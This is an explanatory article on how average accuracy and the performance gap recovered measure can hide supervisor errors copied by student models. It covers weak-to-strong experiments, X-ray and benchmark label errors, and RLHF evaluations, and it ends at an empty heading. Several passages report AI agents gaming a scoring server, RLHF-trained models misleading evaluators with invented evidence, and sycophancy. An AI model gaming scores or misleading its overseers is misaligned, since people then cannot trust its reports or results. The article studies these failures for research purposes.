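# When average accuracy gains hide the supervisor errors a student model has copied

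## Supervisors, students and average scores

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input, such as an X-ray image, with a label, such as "pneumonia". A training algorithm gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its outputs closer to the labels. Developers then score the model on a test set of cases they kept out of training, and usually report its accuracy, the share of those cases it gets right.

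This procedure does not check the labels. If the labels are wrong for some kind of case, training pushes the model towards the wrong answer there, just as it pushes it towards the right answer elsewhere. The *supervisor* is the person, group or model whose labels or judgements train another model, and the *student* is the model trained on them. A student can become more accurate than its supervisor, sometimes by a wide margin, and still repeat some of the supervisor's mistakes. The accuracy figure alone will not show those mistakes.

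### Three fallible supervisors

Paying radiologists to label hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays would cost too much, so the makers of the large public collections took labels from reports that radiologists had already written. For CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 X-rays from Stanford Hospital, a rule-based program searched each report for 14 findings. The supervisor here combines a doctor's report with a program's reading of it, and either can be wrong. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report that found no sign of pneumonia in a patient whose doctors wanted to check for it. The program picked up the word and labelled the image as pneumonia.

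Rafferty and Rajan also had two radiologists review 120 images from each of two collections. Each radiologist agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels overall. The sample represented six categories equally, including some that are hard to see on an X-ray, so these figures don't give an error rate for the collections as a whole. For about a fifth of the images, one radiologist accepted the label and the other rejected it.

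Human preference judgements are the usual supervisor for chatbots. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a *reward model* to their choices. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the reward model gives each answer *y* a number *r*(*y*), and training fits those numbers so that

P(rater prefers *y* to *y′*) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high reward. The reward model is the raters' student, and the chatbot learns from them at one remove.

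*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings that raters tend to choose the longer of two answers and to reward answers that match the user's beliefs. A preference label records which answer the rater chose but not why, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out, so a reward model can learn these habits along with the rater's judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines the effect on prompts in which the user states something false. If the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average reward than correcting ones, even light training on that reward makes the chatbot agree with false statements more often than before.

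The supervisor can also be another model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a language model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to label training data for one with four billion. The small model judged which of two chat answers people preferred, and whether maths solutions and pieces of code were correct. It did better than chance but much worse than the larger model could do when trained on proper labels.

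### Reference labels, slips and systematic errors

Identifying a supervisor's errors requires *reference labels*, the best available record of the right answers, obtained independently of the supervisor. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) used reference labels for 500 CheXpert studies. Five radiologists had labelled the images without seeing the reports, and their majority vote served as the reference. Another radiologist had labelled the same studies from the summary section of each report, without seeing the images. Comparing the two sets shows where labels taken from reports are wrong.

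The report labels are often wrong about enlarged hearts. The five radiologists found 151 of them, and the report labels were negative for 101 of those. One cause Jain and colleagues give is that intensive-care patients have many X-rays in a row, and a report may leave out an enlarged heart unless something important about it has changed. This is a *systematic error*, a supervisor mistake that recurs on a recognisable kind of case, so that a student can learn it. Tubes and chest drains often show up in intensive-care X-rays. A student trained on report labels could therefore learn to answer "no enlarged heart" for images that show both an enlarged heart and tubes, and its answer would match the labels.

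In another of their cases, a report failed to mention fluid around a patient's lung, and the reviewing radiologist attributed this to an error in the report. Unless the same omission recurs in reports on similar images, it is a *slip*, a supervisor mistake that follows no pattern the student could learn.

The words "the student could learn" matter in both definitions. Suppose a radiologist misses more fractures at the end of a long shift. A hospital manager with the rota could find this pattern, but a student that receives only the images could not, so for that student the missed fractures are slips. If the student also receives the time stamps, the missed fractures become a systematic error. It is therefore hard to classify a single mistake on its own.

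Reference labels can also be wrong. Five radiologists can make the same mistake, and an image may not show enough to settle the diagnosis. In some of the disagreements Jain and colleagues describe, the report's author had the patient's earlier X-rays and the five radiologists did not, so it is not clear that the reference label deserves more trust than the report. Preference judgements are harder to check, because the best available record of which answer is better is often more human judgements.

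### The weak-to-strong experiment

Most of the vocabulary for comparing a student with its supervisor comes from an experiment that OpenAI published in December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked with language models from the GPT-4 family. These had all gone through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. The experiment has three steps:

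1. Create a weak supervisor. The researchers take a small model and train it on reference labels for one half of a dataset. The small model then predicts labels for the other half, and some of its predictions are wrong.
2. Train a strong student. They take a much larger model and train it on the small model's predictions. It never sees the reference labels.
3. Train a ceiling. They train another copy of the larger model on reference labels. This *reference-trained model* shows what the student could have done with a better supervisor.

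They then score all three models against reference labels on test cases that none of them trained on.

The small model stands in for human supervisors. Developers currently steer chatbots with human judgements, which works as long as people can tell good output from bad. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a plain-language account of the research, gives the example of a future system that writes millions of lines of code which even experts would struggle to understand, making people the weak supervisors. Nobody can test human supervision of such a system yet, and if they could, they would have no reference labels to score the results. Researchers can cheaply repeat the experiment with a small model supervising a large one, and they know the right answers.

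Training rewards the student for reproducing its supervisor's labels, mistakes included, and with unlimited data Burns and colleagues would expect it to do just that. They hope it can still beat its supervisor because the larger student model has already learned most of the relevant ability in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked for. The labels then only have to show the student which task to do, and rather poor labels may be enough for that.

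Burns and colleagues discuss two weaknesses of the stand-in that would make their results too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, having trained on so much human writing, so human mistakes may be easier for them to copy than small models' mistakes are for today's large models. The large models had also been trained on a great deal of human text relevant to the test questions, so knowledge that no human has written down could be harder to draw out.

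### Performance gap recovered

To put the results on one scale, Burns and colleagues defined the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. It is the student's gain over the supervisor, divided by the reference-trained model's gain over the supervisor:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (reference-trained model − supervisor)

Each term is a score on the same test set, usually accuracy. If the supervisor gets 60% of the cases right, the student 70% and the reference-trained model 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well as if it had learned from reference labels, and a PGR of 0 means that it did no better than its supervisor. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, notes in its write-up of the method that a student imitating its supervisor perfectly, including its errors, would have a PGR of 0.

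PGR is a ratio, so it depends heavily on the size of the gap. If the reference-trained model in the example had reached only 64%, a student at 62% would also have a PGR of 0.5, but its gain would be two points instead of ten. It helps to check the three scores behind a PGR before comparing it with another.

Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task. The most encouraging results came from 22 standard language datasets, covering topics such as common sense, ethics and sentiment in text, all converted to yes-or-no questions. When GPT-4 was trained in the plain way on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model), it typically recovered about half of the gap.

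An extra term in the training objective raised this to nearly 80%. In plain training, the student pays a penalty for departing from the supervisor's label. The new term adds a penalty for departing from the student's own best guess, hardened into a firm yes or no:

loss = (1 − α) × (distance from supervisor's label) + α × (distance from student's own firm guess)

For the largest students, the weight α rose to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. The student's own predictions then counted for three times as much as the supervisor's labels, so a student that confidently disagreed with a label could keep disagreeing. The 80% figure is a median over the datasets for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Plain training had recovered only about 25% for that pair, so the improvement there was larger than "from half to 80%" suggests. On some datasets the extra term hardly helped or made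 results worse.

On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and passed 40% only where supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

Reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots, had the worst results. Plain training usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, and the confidence term did not work on this data. The reference labels were human preference judgements from the data behind ChatGPT, so even a PGR of 1 would only have meant doing as well as a model trained directly on the raters' choices, which reflected whatever habits those raters had.

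These figures are now out of date. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports a study by Wen and colleagues that used the same three steps and the same measure. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on the chat-preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as automated researchers, reached 0.97 after a further five days. Their best method then scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. It brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with the company's own training system.

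The automated researchers also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with supervision. On the maths task, one of them noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it skipped the supervisor and told the strong model to pick that answer. Anthropic had to examine the method to catch this, and it disqualified the entry.

PGR is calculated from three averages, and in an average, a corrected slip counts as much as a corrected systematic error. New mistakes on one kind of case can also cancel out improvements on another. Burns and colleagues saw signs that their students were copying some of the supervisors' errors, and suspected that much depends on how easy those errors are to imitate. Whether a student has recovered half the gap or nearly all of it, its PGR doesn't show which of the supervisor's mistakes the student corrected.

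## How a rising average can leave systematic errors untouched

When a student scores higher than its supervisor, it has put right some of the supervisor's mistakes and usually added some of its own. To separate the two, divide the test cases into those the supervisor gets right, according to the reference labels, and those it gets wrong. The cases it gets wrong form the *supervisor-error set*. Their share of the whole test is the supervisor's error rate, *e*. Two more rates describe the student:

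- The *retention rate*, *r*, is the share of the cases the supervisor gets right that the student also gets right.
- The *correction rate*, *c*, is the share of the supervisor-error set that the student gets right.

The student's accuracy is the average of these two rates, weighted by the size of each part of the test:

student accuracy = (1 − e)·r + e·c

The supervisor's accuracy is 1 − e. Subtracting it leaves the student's gain:

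gain = e·c − (1 − e)(1 − r)

The term e·c counts the cases where the student is right and the supervisor wrong, and (1 − e)(1 − r) counts the cases where the student spoils a right answer. A perfect copy of the supervisor has r = 1 and c = 0, so its gain is zero. (If the supervisor's own labels served as the answer key, the same copy would score 100%.)

Answers that the supervisor got right and the student gets wrong can only lower the gain. A student that beats its supervisor on the same test must therefore have corrected some of the supervisor's errors, and the share it corrected must be at least the gain divided by e, the supervisor's error rate. This rules out the worst case, in which the student has learned only to imitate.

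Slips are much easier to correct than systematic errors. A student that has learned the task well will often give the right answer where its supervisor slipped, but training rewards it for reproducing the supervisor's systematic errors. A student could therefore correct many slips and score well above its supervisor while keeping every systematic error.

### Two students with the same score

Take an invented test of 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers. The supervisor gets 800 right. Of its 200 mistakes, 150 are slips and 50 are systematic errors. Two students train on its labels, with these results:

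| Cases | Number | Student A gets right | Student B gets right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor right | 800 | 780 | 750 |
| Supervisor wrong: slips | 150 | 130 | 120 |
| Supervisor wrong: systematic errors | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 910 | 910 |

Both students score 91%, 11 points above the supervisor. If a reference-trained model scores 95%, both have a PGR of 11/15, or 0.73. But Student A has corrected none of the systematic errors, while Student B has corrected 80% of them.

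A student could reach a perfect PGR of 1 without correcting any of the 50 systematic errors. If it got everything else right, it would score 95%, the same as the reference-trained model, whose own 50 errors could be on completely different cases. On this test, only a score above 95% would prove that a student had corrected any systematic errors.

The correction rate separates the students better. It is 65% (130/200) for Student A and 80% (160/200) for Student B, but it still averages over both kinds of mistake. A student that corrected all 150 slips and no systematic errors would have a correction rate of 75%, not far below Student B's. Distinguishing that student from Student B requires sorting the supervisor's mistakes by kind.

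Along with its corrections, Student B changes 50 of the supervisor's right answers to wrong ones, compared with 20 for Student A. If every mistake were equally harmful, there would be no reason to prefer either student. But Student A's 50 systematic errors may all fall on one kind of patient or question, where its answer is wrong every time. They are also harder to notice because they all occur where student and supervisor agree, so a reviewer who looks through the disagreements will find Student B's 50 new mistakes but none of Student A's systematic errors.

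### Working out the correction rate from published figures

Papers on weak supervision usually report accuracies, but these alone don't determine the correction rate. With a supervisor at 80% and a student at 91%, it could be anything from 55% to 100%. The only other figure needed to calculate it is *agreement*, the share of test cases on which the student and supervisor give the same answer.

On a task with two possible answers, two models that are both wrong must have given the same wrong answer. Agreement is therefore the share of cases where both are right plus the share where both are wrong. The share where both are wrong is whatever remains after removing the cases at least one of them gets right:

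both wrong = 1 − student accuracy − supervisor accuracy + both right

Putting this into the sum and solving for the share where both are right gives

both right = (student accuracy + supervisor accuracy + agreement − 1) / 2

Student A and the supervisor agree on 850 of 1,000 cases, 780 where both are right and 70 where both are wrong, so agreement is 85%. The formula gives the same share of cases where both are right, (0.91 + 0.80 + 0.85 − 1)/2 = 0.78. Student A is right on 91% of cases, so it is right and the supervisor wrong on 91% − 78% = 13% of them. Dividing this by the supervisor's 20% error rate gives a correction rate of 65%. For Student B, agreement is 79%, the share where both are right is 75%, and the correction rate is 16/20, or 80%.

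The same algebra can be rearranged into a form that is quicker to use:

c = 1/2 + (student accuracy − agreement) / 2e

So a student has corrected more than half of its supervisor's mistakes only if its accuracy is higher than its agreement with the supervisor.

In their weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues found that agreement between student and supervisor was consistently high with plain training, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Shared right answers cannot exceed the supervisor's accuracy, so any agreement above that level must come from shared mistakes. The extra confidence term lowered agreement a good deal. In a few of the settings where it worked best, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, which on a two-answer task means the student corrected more than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

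They also plotted agreement separately for the cases the supervisor got right and the cases it got wrong. On two-answer tasks, agreement on the first group is the retention rate, and agreement on the second is one minus the correction rate. The confidence term reduced agreement mostly on the cases the supervisor got wrong, which is where one would want a reduction. But the plots don't divide those cases into slips and systematic errors.

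These formulas are sensitive to rounding. If all three figures for Student A were rounded to whole percentages, its correction rate could be between about 62% and 68%. For a supervisor that is right 95% of the time, the uncertainty grows to ten points or more in each direction, because the same rounding error applies to a much smaller set of mistakes.

With more than two possible answers, both models can be wrong in different ways, and ordinary agreement misses those cases. The formula for "both right" still works if one replaces agreement with the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, discuss this quantity and its main weakness: two accurate models will overlap a lot by chance. If their mistakes had nothing to do with each other, the expected overlap would be

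chance overlap = (accuracy 1 × accuracy 2) + (error rate 1 × error rate 2)

If their errors were independent, either student and the supervisor would both be right or both be wrong on 0.91 × 0.80 + 0.09 × 0.20, or 74.6%, of cases. *Error consistency*, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the agreement beyond this chance level divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond it. It is 0.41 for Student A and 0.17 for Student B. At zero, a student would be as accurate on the cases the supervisor got wrong as on the rest, so its correction rate would be 91%. Both students have lower correction rates than that, though cases that are hard for everyone would lower the rate just as copying would.

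Goel and colleagues also published a more detailed breakdown than most, after repeating the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the language datasets that Burns and colleagues had used. On average, the supervisors were right 79.2% of the time and the students 82.5%. Those averages show only that the students corrected at least 16% of the supervisors' errors. The researchers then divided the test cases into four groups, by whether the supervisor and the reference-trained model were each right. The students got 71.9% right where only the supervisor was wrong, which is far better than the averages could establish. But they got just 42.2% right where only the supervisor was right, so they lost more than half of the right answers that only the supervisor could have taught them.

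These groups record only which model was right, so readers need the individual cases to see whether the remaining mistakes have something in common. Goel and colleagues ask researchers to release their models' case-by-case predictions along with the overall scores. Anyone with those predictions could compute all the rates above and then examine the uncorrected cases.

### Other ways an average misleads

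A gain in accuracy guarantees that a student has corrected some of its supervisor's errors only if the gain is measured against the supervisor. Developers often compare a new model with its previous version instead. The students that Goel and colleagues used scored 75.1% before they were trained on the supervisor's labels, and they gained 7.4 points from the training. A perfect copy of the supervisor would have gained 4.1 points without correcting a single mistake, and the students beat the supervisor by the other 3.3 points.

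Omitting the student's accuracy before training can also mislead. In some of the chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, a large model solved fewer puzzles after being trained on a much weaker model's answers than it had before. Such a student can still beat its supervisor, and so have a positive performance gap recovered (PGR), even though the training made it less accurate.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students trained by several supervisors. They prove for a simple class of students that beating the supervision the student trained on, beating the best single supervisor, and matching a student trained on correct labels do not imply one another. They also show that supervisors with the same average error need not be equally good teachers. In two cases they construct, the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in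 the other, depending on whether the supervisors' large errors are of a kind the student can represent. Their proofs cover only linear students and squared error, and all their experiments use synthetic data, so one can infer little about the size of these effects in language models.

Averaging over tasks causes a similar problem. Burns and colleagues summarised their language results as medians over 22 datasets. The median lies between the eleventh and twelfth ranked results, so the ten worst could all fall to zero without changing it. They also plotted every dataset separately, but replaced the names with random numbers for confidentiality. A reader can see that a student did badly on dataset 14, say, but not whether it was about ethics or grammar.

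The most serious omission is leaving the cases where the supervisor goes wrong out of the test set. Suppose the test in the invented example had left out the 50 cases that the supervisor systematically gets wrong. Of the remaining 950 cases, Student A gets 910 right, or 95.8%, and Student B gets 870 right, or 91.6%. A developer would pick Student A because of its four-point lead, even though it has kept every systematic error. If the missing kind of case made up a fifth of the cases in actual use, with everything else in the same proportions, Student A's accuracy would be about 77% and Student B's about 89%.

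Burns and colleagues found something similar in another chess experiment. They trained models on correct solutions, but only to puzzles that people find easy, with upper limits between 800 and 1300 on the Elo scale that chess players use. The training improved the models' performance on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2000 or above they did about the same as before or slightly worse. A test without hard puzzles would have shown only the improvement. Since there was no weak supervisor and all the labels were correct, the failure on hard puzzles came entirely from what the training data left out.

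Cleaning up a supervisor's labels can create the same gap. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn that simply filtering out wrong labels may leave a worse set of questions, and that the student may then generalise badly to hard ones. This makes sense if the supervisor's mistakes are mostly on hard questions, because removing the mistakes removes those questions too. If a developer filtered the test set the same way, the score would not reflect the student's weakness on hard questions.

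### Choosing methods by one number

When a research team tries hundreds of training methods and keeps whichever scores highest, any weakness in the score affects what they keep. In Anthropic's April 2026 study, for example, AI agents working as automated researchers sent their predictions to a server, which returned a score called performance gap recovered (PGR). Wen and colleagues had removed the reference labels from the agents' workspaces and set no limit on submissions. PGR on chat preferences rose from 0.23 to 0.97 over 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

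On the invented test, a PGR of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 94.6%. A student could reach that accuracy while still making all 50 systematic errors. Whether anything similar happened in the real study is unknown, because neither Wen and colleagues nor Anthropic, in its shorter summary, reports separate results for the cases the supervisor got right and wrong. The code and datasets are public, so other researchers could produce this breakdown.

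One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.75, trains the student on only half of the supervisor's labels. It chooses them using the strong model's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model represents each example internally. It gives priority to labels that a simple classifier can predict from the embeddings, and to labels that match those of similar examples. A slip will usually fail both checks because the supervisor labelled similar cases correctly, but a systematic error could easily pass both because similar cases carry the same wrong label. If so, the method would discard slips and keep systematic errors, and it would still raise PGR. The published results don't show how often this happened.

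Results on other tasks give some idea of how much the scores depended on the original data. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' leading methods for chat preferences to maths and code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best one carried over to both. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code, because it relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before any training, and those were much weaker for code. This weakness hadn't shown up in its chat score because the guesses were good enough on chat.

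The production-scale trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced a gain of 0.5 points, which is within measurement noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method it tried the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues' fuller account gives its PGR as 0.78 on chat preferences, so it was not the method that had reached 0.97. The method estimates how reliable each supervisor label is and corrects doubtful labels towards the strong model's own opinion. At production scale, the strong model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect that they asked for those preferences in the wrong way, since they only tried having the model pick "A" or "B" without reasoning first.

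That result is weak evidence against the method, and even weaker evidence about systematic errors. Replacing Student A with Student B would also leave average accuracy unchanged, even though it would correct 40 of the 50 systematic errors. Neither a flat average nor a rising one shows whether systematic errors have been corrected.

Some of the agents had gamed the score, so Wen and colleagues recommend that any method found by automated researchers be tested on datasets that were not used in the search.

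In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner changed the scoring. They had newer agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, such as deception and agreeing with users' false beliefs. For each kind, they used three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. As with a worst-group score, which is a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, success elsewhere cannot make up for a complete failure.

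If slips and systematic errors were separate benchmarks in the invented example, this measure would give Student A zero and Student B 80%. But that requires someone to have already separated the two kinds of mistake. If both were in one benchmark, Student A would have closed 65% of the distance, and nothing in the score would show the problem.

Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each kind of misbehaviour hidden from the agents. The top methods on the agents' leaderboards beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, the result did not generalise. The study supports using several scores when choosing a method, but it provides no direct evidence about copied errors because it had no weak supervisor.

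Choosing the best of many methods adds a further bias. Chen and colleagues point out that the winner in their own results has the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so part of its lead is luck. Suppose 150 students all have a true accuracy of 91%, and each takes its own test of 1,000 randomly chosen cases. The best of them will typically score a little over 93%. With the supervisor at 80% and the reference-trained model at 95%, this luck alone would raise the PGR from 0.73 to nearly 0.9. Retesting the winner on new cases would remove this bias, but new cases drawn in the same way would still lack any kind of case that the first test lacked. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its summary of the August study: some failures are so rare or so new that no benchmark for them exists.

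## When the supervisor also marks the test

The correction rates in the last section depend on reference labels. A developer who has none may score the student against further labels from its supervisor. On the invented test, this would count the supervisor's 200 wrong answers as correct. Student A would score 85% and Student B 79%, even though the two are equally accurate by the reference labels and Student B has corrected more of the supervisor's mistakes.

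These scores are just the agreement figures from the last section. A student gains a point for every mistake it shares with the supervisor and loses one for every mistake it corrects:

score by supervisor's labels = true accuracy + shared mistakes − corrected mistakes

Each term is a share of the whole test. Student A's sum is 91% + 7% − 13% = 85%, and Student B's is 91% + 4% − 16% = 79%. On questions with more than two possible answers, a mistake counts as shared only if the student and supervisor give the same wrong answer. The supervisor would score 100%, so no student could appear to beat it.

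Adding more labelers doesn't necessarily remove the supervisor's errors from the answer key. If several people with the same training as the supervisor label every test case and the developer takes the majority answer, their careless mistakes will probably fall on different cases, so the vote removes them. But if they all share the supervisor's systematic errors, the majority answer will contain those errors too.

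| Answer key | Student A | Student B | A student with no mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference labels | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| Supervisor's labels | 85% | 79% | 80% |
| Supervisor's labels without the slips | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Scored against the supervisor's labels, Student A beats even the student that makes no mistakes, with or without the slips. Removing the slips widens Student A's lead over Student B from six points to eight. Random errors in an answer key distort the comparison much less. If someone flipped 5% of the reference labels at random, both students would score about 87%.

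### Human approval

Developers often test a chatbot by asking people whether they approve of its answers, and these people are much like the raters who supervised it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured approval and correctness separately. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for the reward-based chatbot training described earlier.

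The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model read a passage, typically around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. People working without a time limit had already established which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem (34 on average).

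For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 evaluators through the freelancing site Upwork and gave them the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

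The training rewards imitated this kind of judgement. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on human verdicts about similar arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot, the evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and this reward correlated better with their verdicts than the full set of tests did (0.59 against 0.49).

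| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Mistaken verdicts overall, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. A developer who saw only the approval figures would have reported three successes. The acceptance rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain them. After training on the verdict-based reward, the model's arguments left evaluators doing worse than chance.

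The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain the missed errors. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

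However, there was a serious problem with how the models were trained. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the reading passages very short. By their estimate, which relied on GPT-4o's judgement, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no passage at all, only the question, the two answers and the model's argument. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check whether its answers were right.

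Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena setting with full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only this setting and did not run the human evaluations again. The programming task had a milder version of the fault, with roughly a third of problem descriptions cut off. According to the critique, the original researchers defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, but their paper doesn't mention it.

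The evaluators' verdicts are still good evidence that people can approve of more answers without more of them being right, but we can't reliably infer from them how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. In the corrected experiment, the model could earn reward by answering correctly, and it did. The risk of approval rising without accuracy is greatest when the supervisor lacks the information or skill to recognise a right answer, the situation the weak-to-strong experiments were designed to imitate.

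*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports another case in which approval rose while honesty fell. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a set of marketplace conversations, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

### Mistakes in the answer key

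Even a test with a fixed answer key can contain the supervisor's mistakes, because a dataset's training and test labels often come from the same process. The X-ray reports described earlier missed 101 of 151 enlarged hearts. On a test scored against those reports, a student would lose a point for each of those 101 that it correctly identified.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and five crowd workers checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest collections. The workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors, so on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. For ImageNet, the standard test of photo recognition,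 the figure was 6%. Experts then checked a sample of ImageNet photos that the algorithm had not flagged and judged 16% of them mislabelled, so ImageNet's true error rate is probably closer to 20%.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds a similar result for ImageNet-Hard, a set of images on which models tend to fail. Accepting additional correct labels raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%, but the models ranked similarly under the original and corrected labels, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings).

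But the ranking almost reversed on the 1,428 mislabelled ImageNet photos for which the workers agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large model, fell from first of 34 to 29th when the corrected labels replaced the original ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes, but say they have not ruled out other causes.

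The reversal probably exaggerates the difference. A model that gives the original label for one of these photos cannot also give the corrected one, so some reversal is automatic. The proposed corrections also came from a ResNet-50's predictions, which may have favoured similar models and helped ResNet-50 itself rise to second place. Still, this pattern could lead a developer to choose the wrong model when label errors are common. If these photos made up 9% of the test instead of 3%, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, but ResNet-50 would still lead on the original ones.

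If a test's labels contain errors, a model that reproduces those errors can score higher than one that makes no mistakes. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed the 400,000 scanned pages of the main dataset for sorting documents into types such as letters and invoices. They found about 10.5% of the labels wrong, judged by category definitions they wrote themselves because the dataset's creators never published any. The best reported accuracy is 98.8%. If the test pages have the same error rate as the whole dataset, a classifier that made no mistakes would score only 89.5%, and a model at 98.8% must have matched the wrong label on nearly nine in ten of the mislabelled pages.

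Part of this may be memorisation, since 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. But the error rate also varies widely by document type, at 31.3% for letters and 1.5% for résumés, so a model might well learn some of the errors as a pattern.

Language-model tests also have faulty answer keys, but the models haven't always learned the same faults. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions across many disciplines. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited it in *HLE-Verified*. They approved 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked explanation, which doesn't affect scores. On the text questions where they changed the wording or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Across all the text questions, the seven models in their main results gained 8 to 12 percentage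 points each, and none overtook another.

These faults seem to have lowered everyone's score, as random errors would. The audit may also have biased the new answer key slightly in the models' favour, because the experts consulted models' answers when looking for and fixing faults.

A model can match a faulty answer key because it has already seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming tasks, each scored by automated tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, most often tests that rejected working solutions. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written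 reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes.

A model's score may be misleading if the model often agrees with labels known to be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks, several of them tests for reward models. They flagged a label as suspect if stronger models were less likely to agree with it than weaker ones. One highly ranked reward model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel could not tell which from its answers.

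The method depends on the stronger models being right when they agree that a label is wrong. If those models share a mistake, the method can flag a correct label as wrong.

### Models as judges

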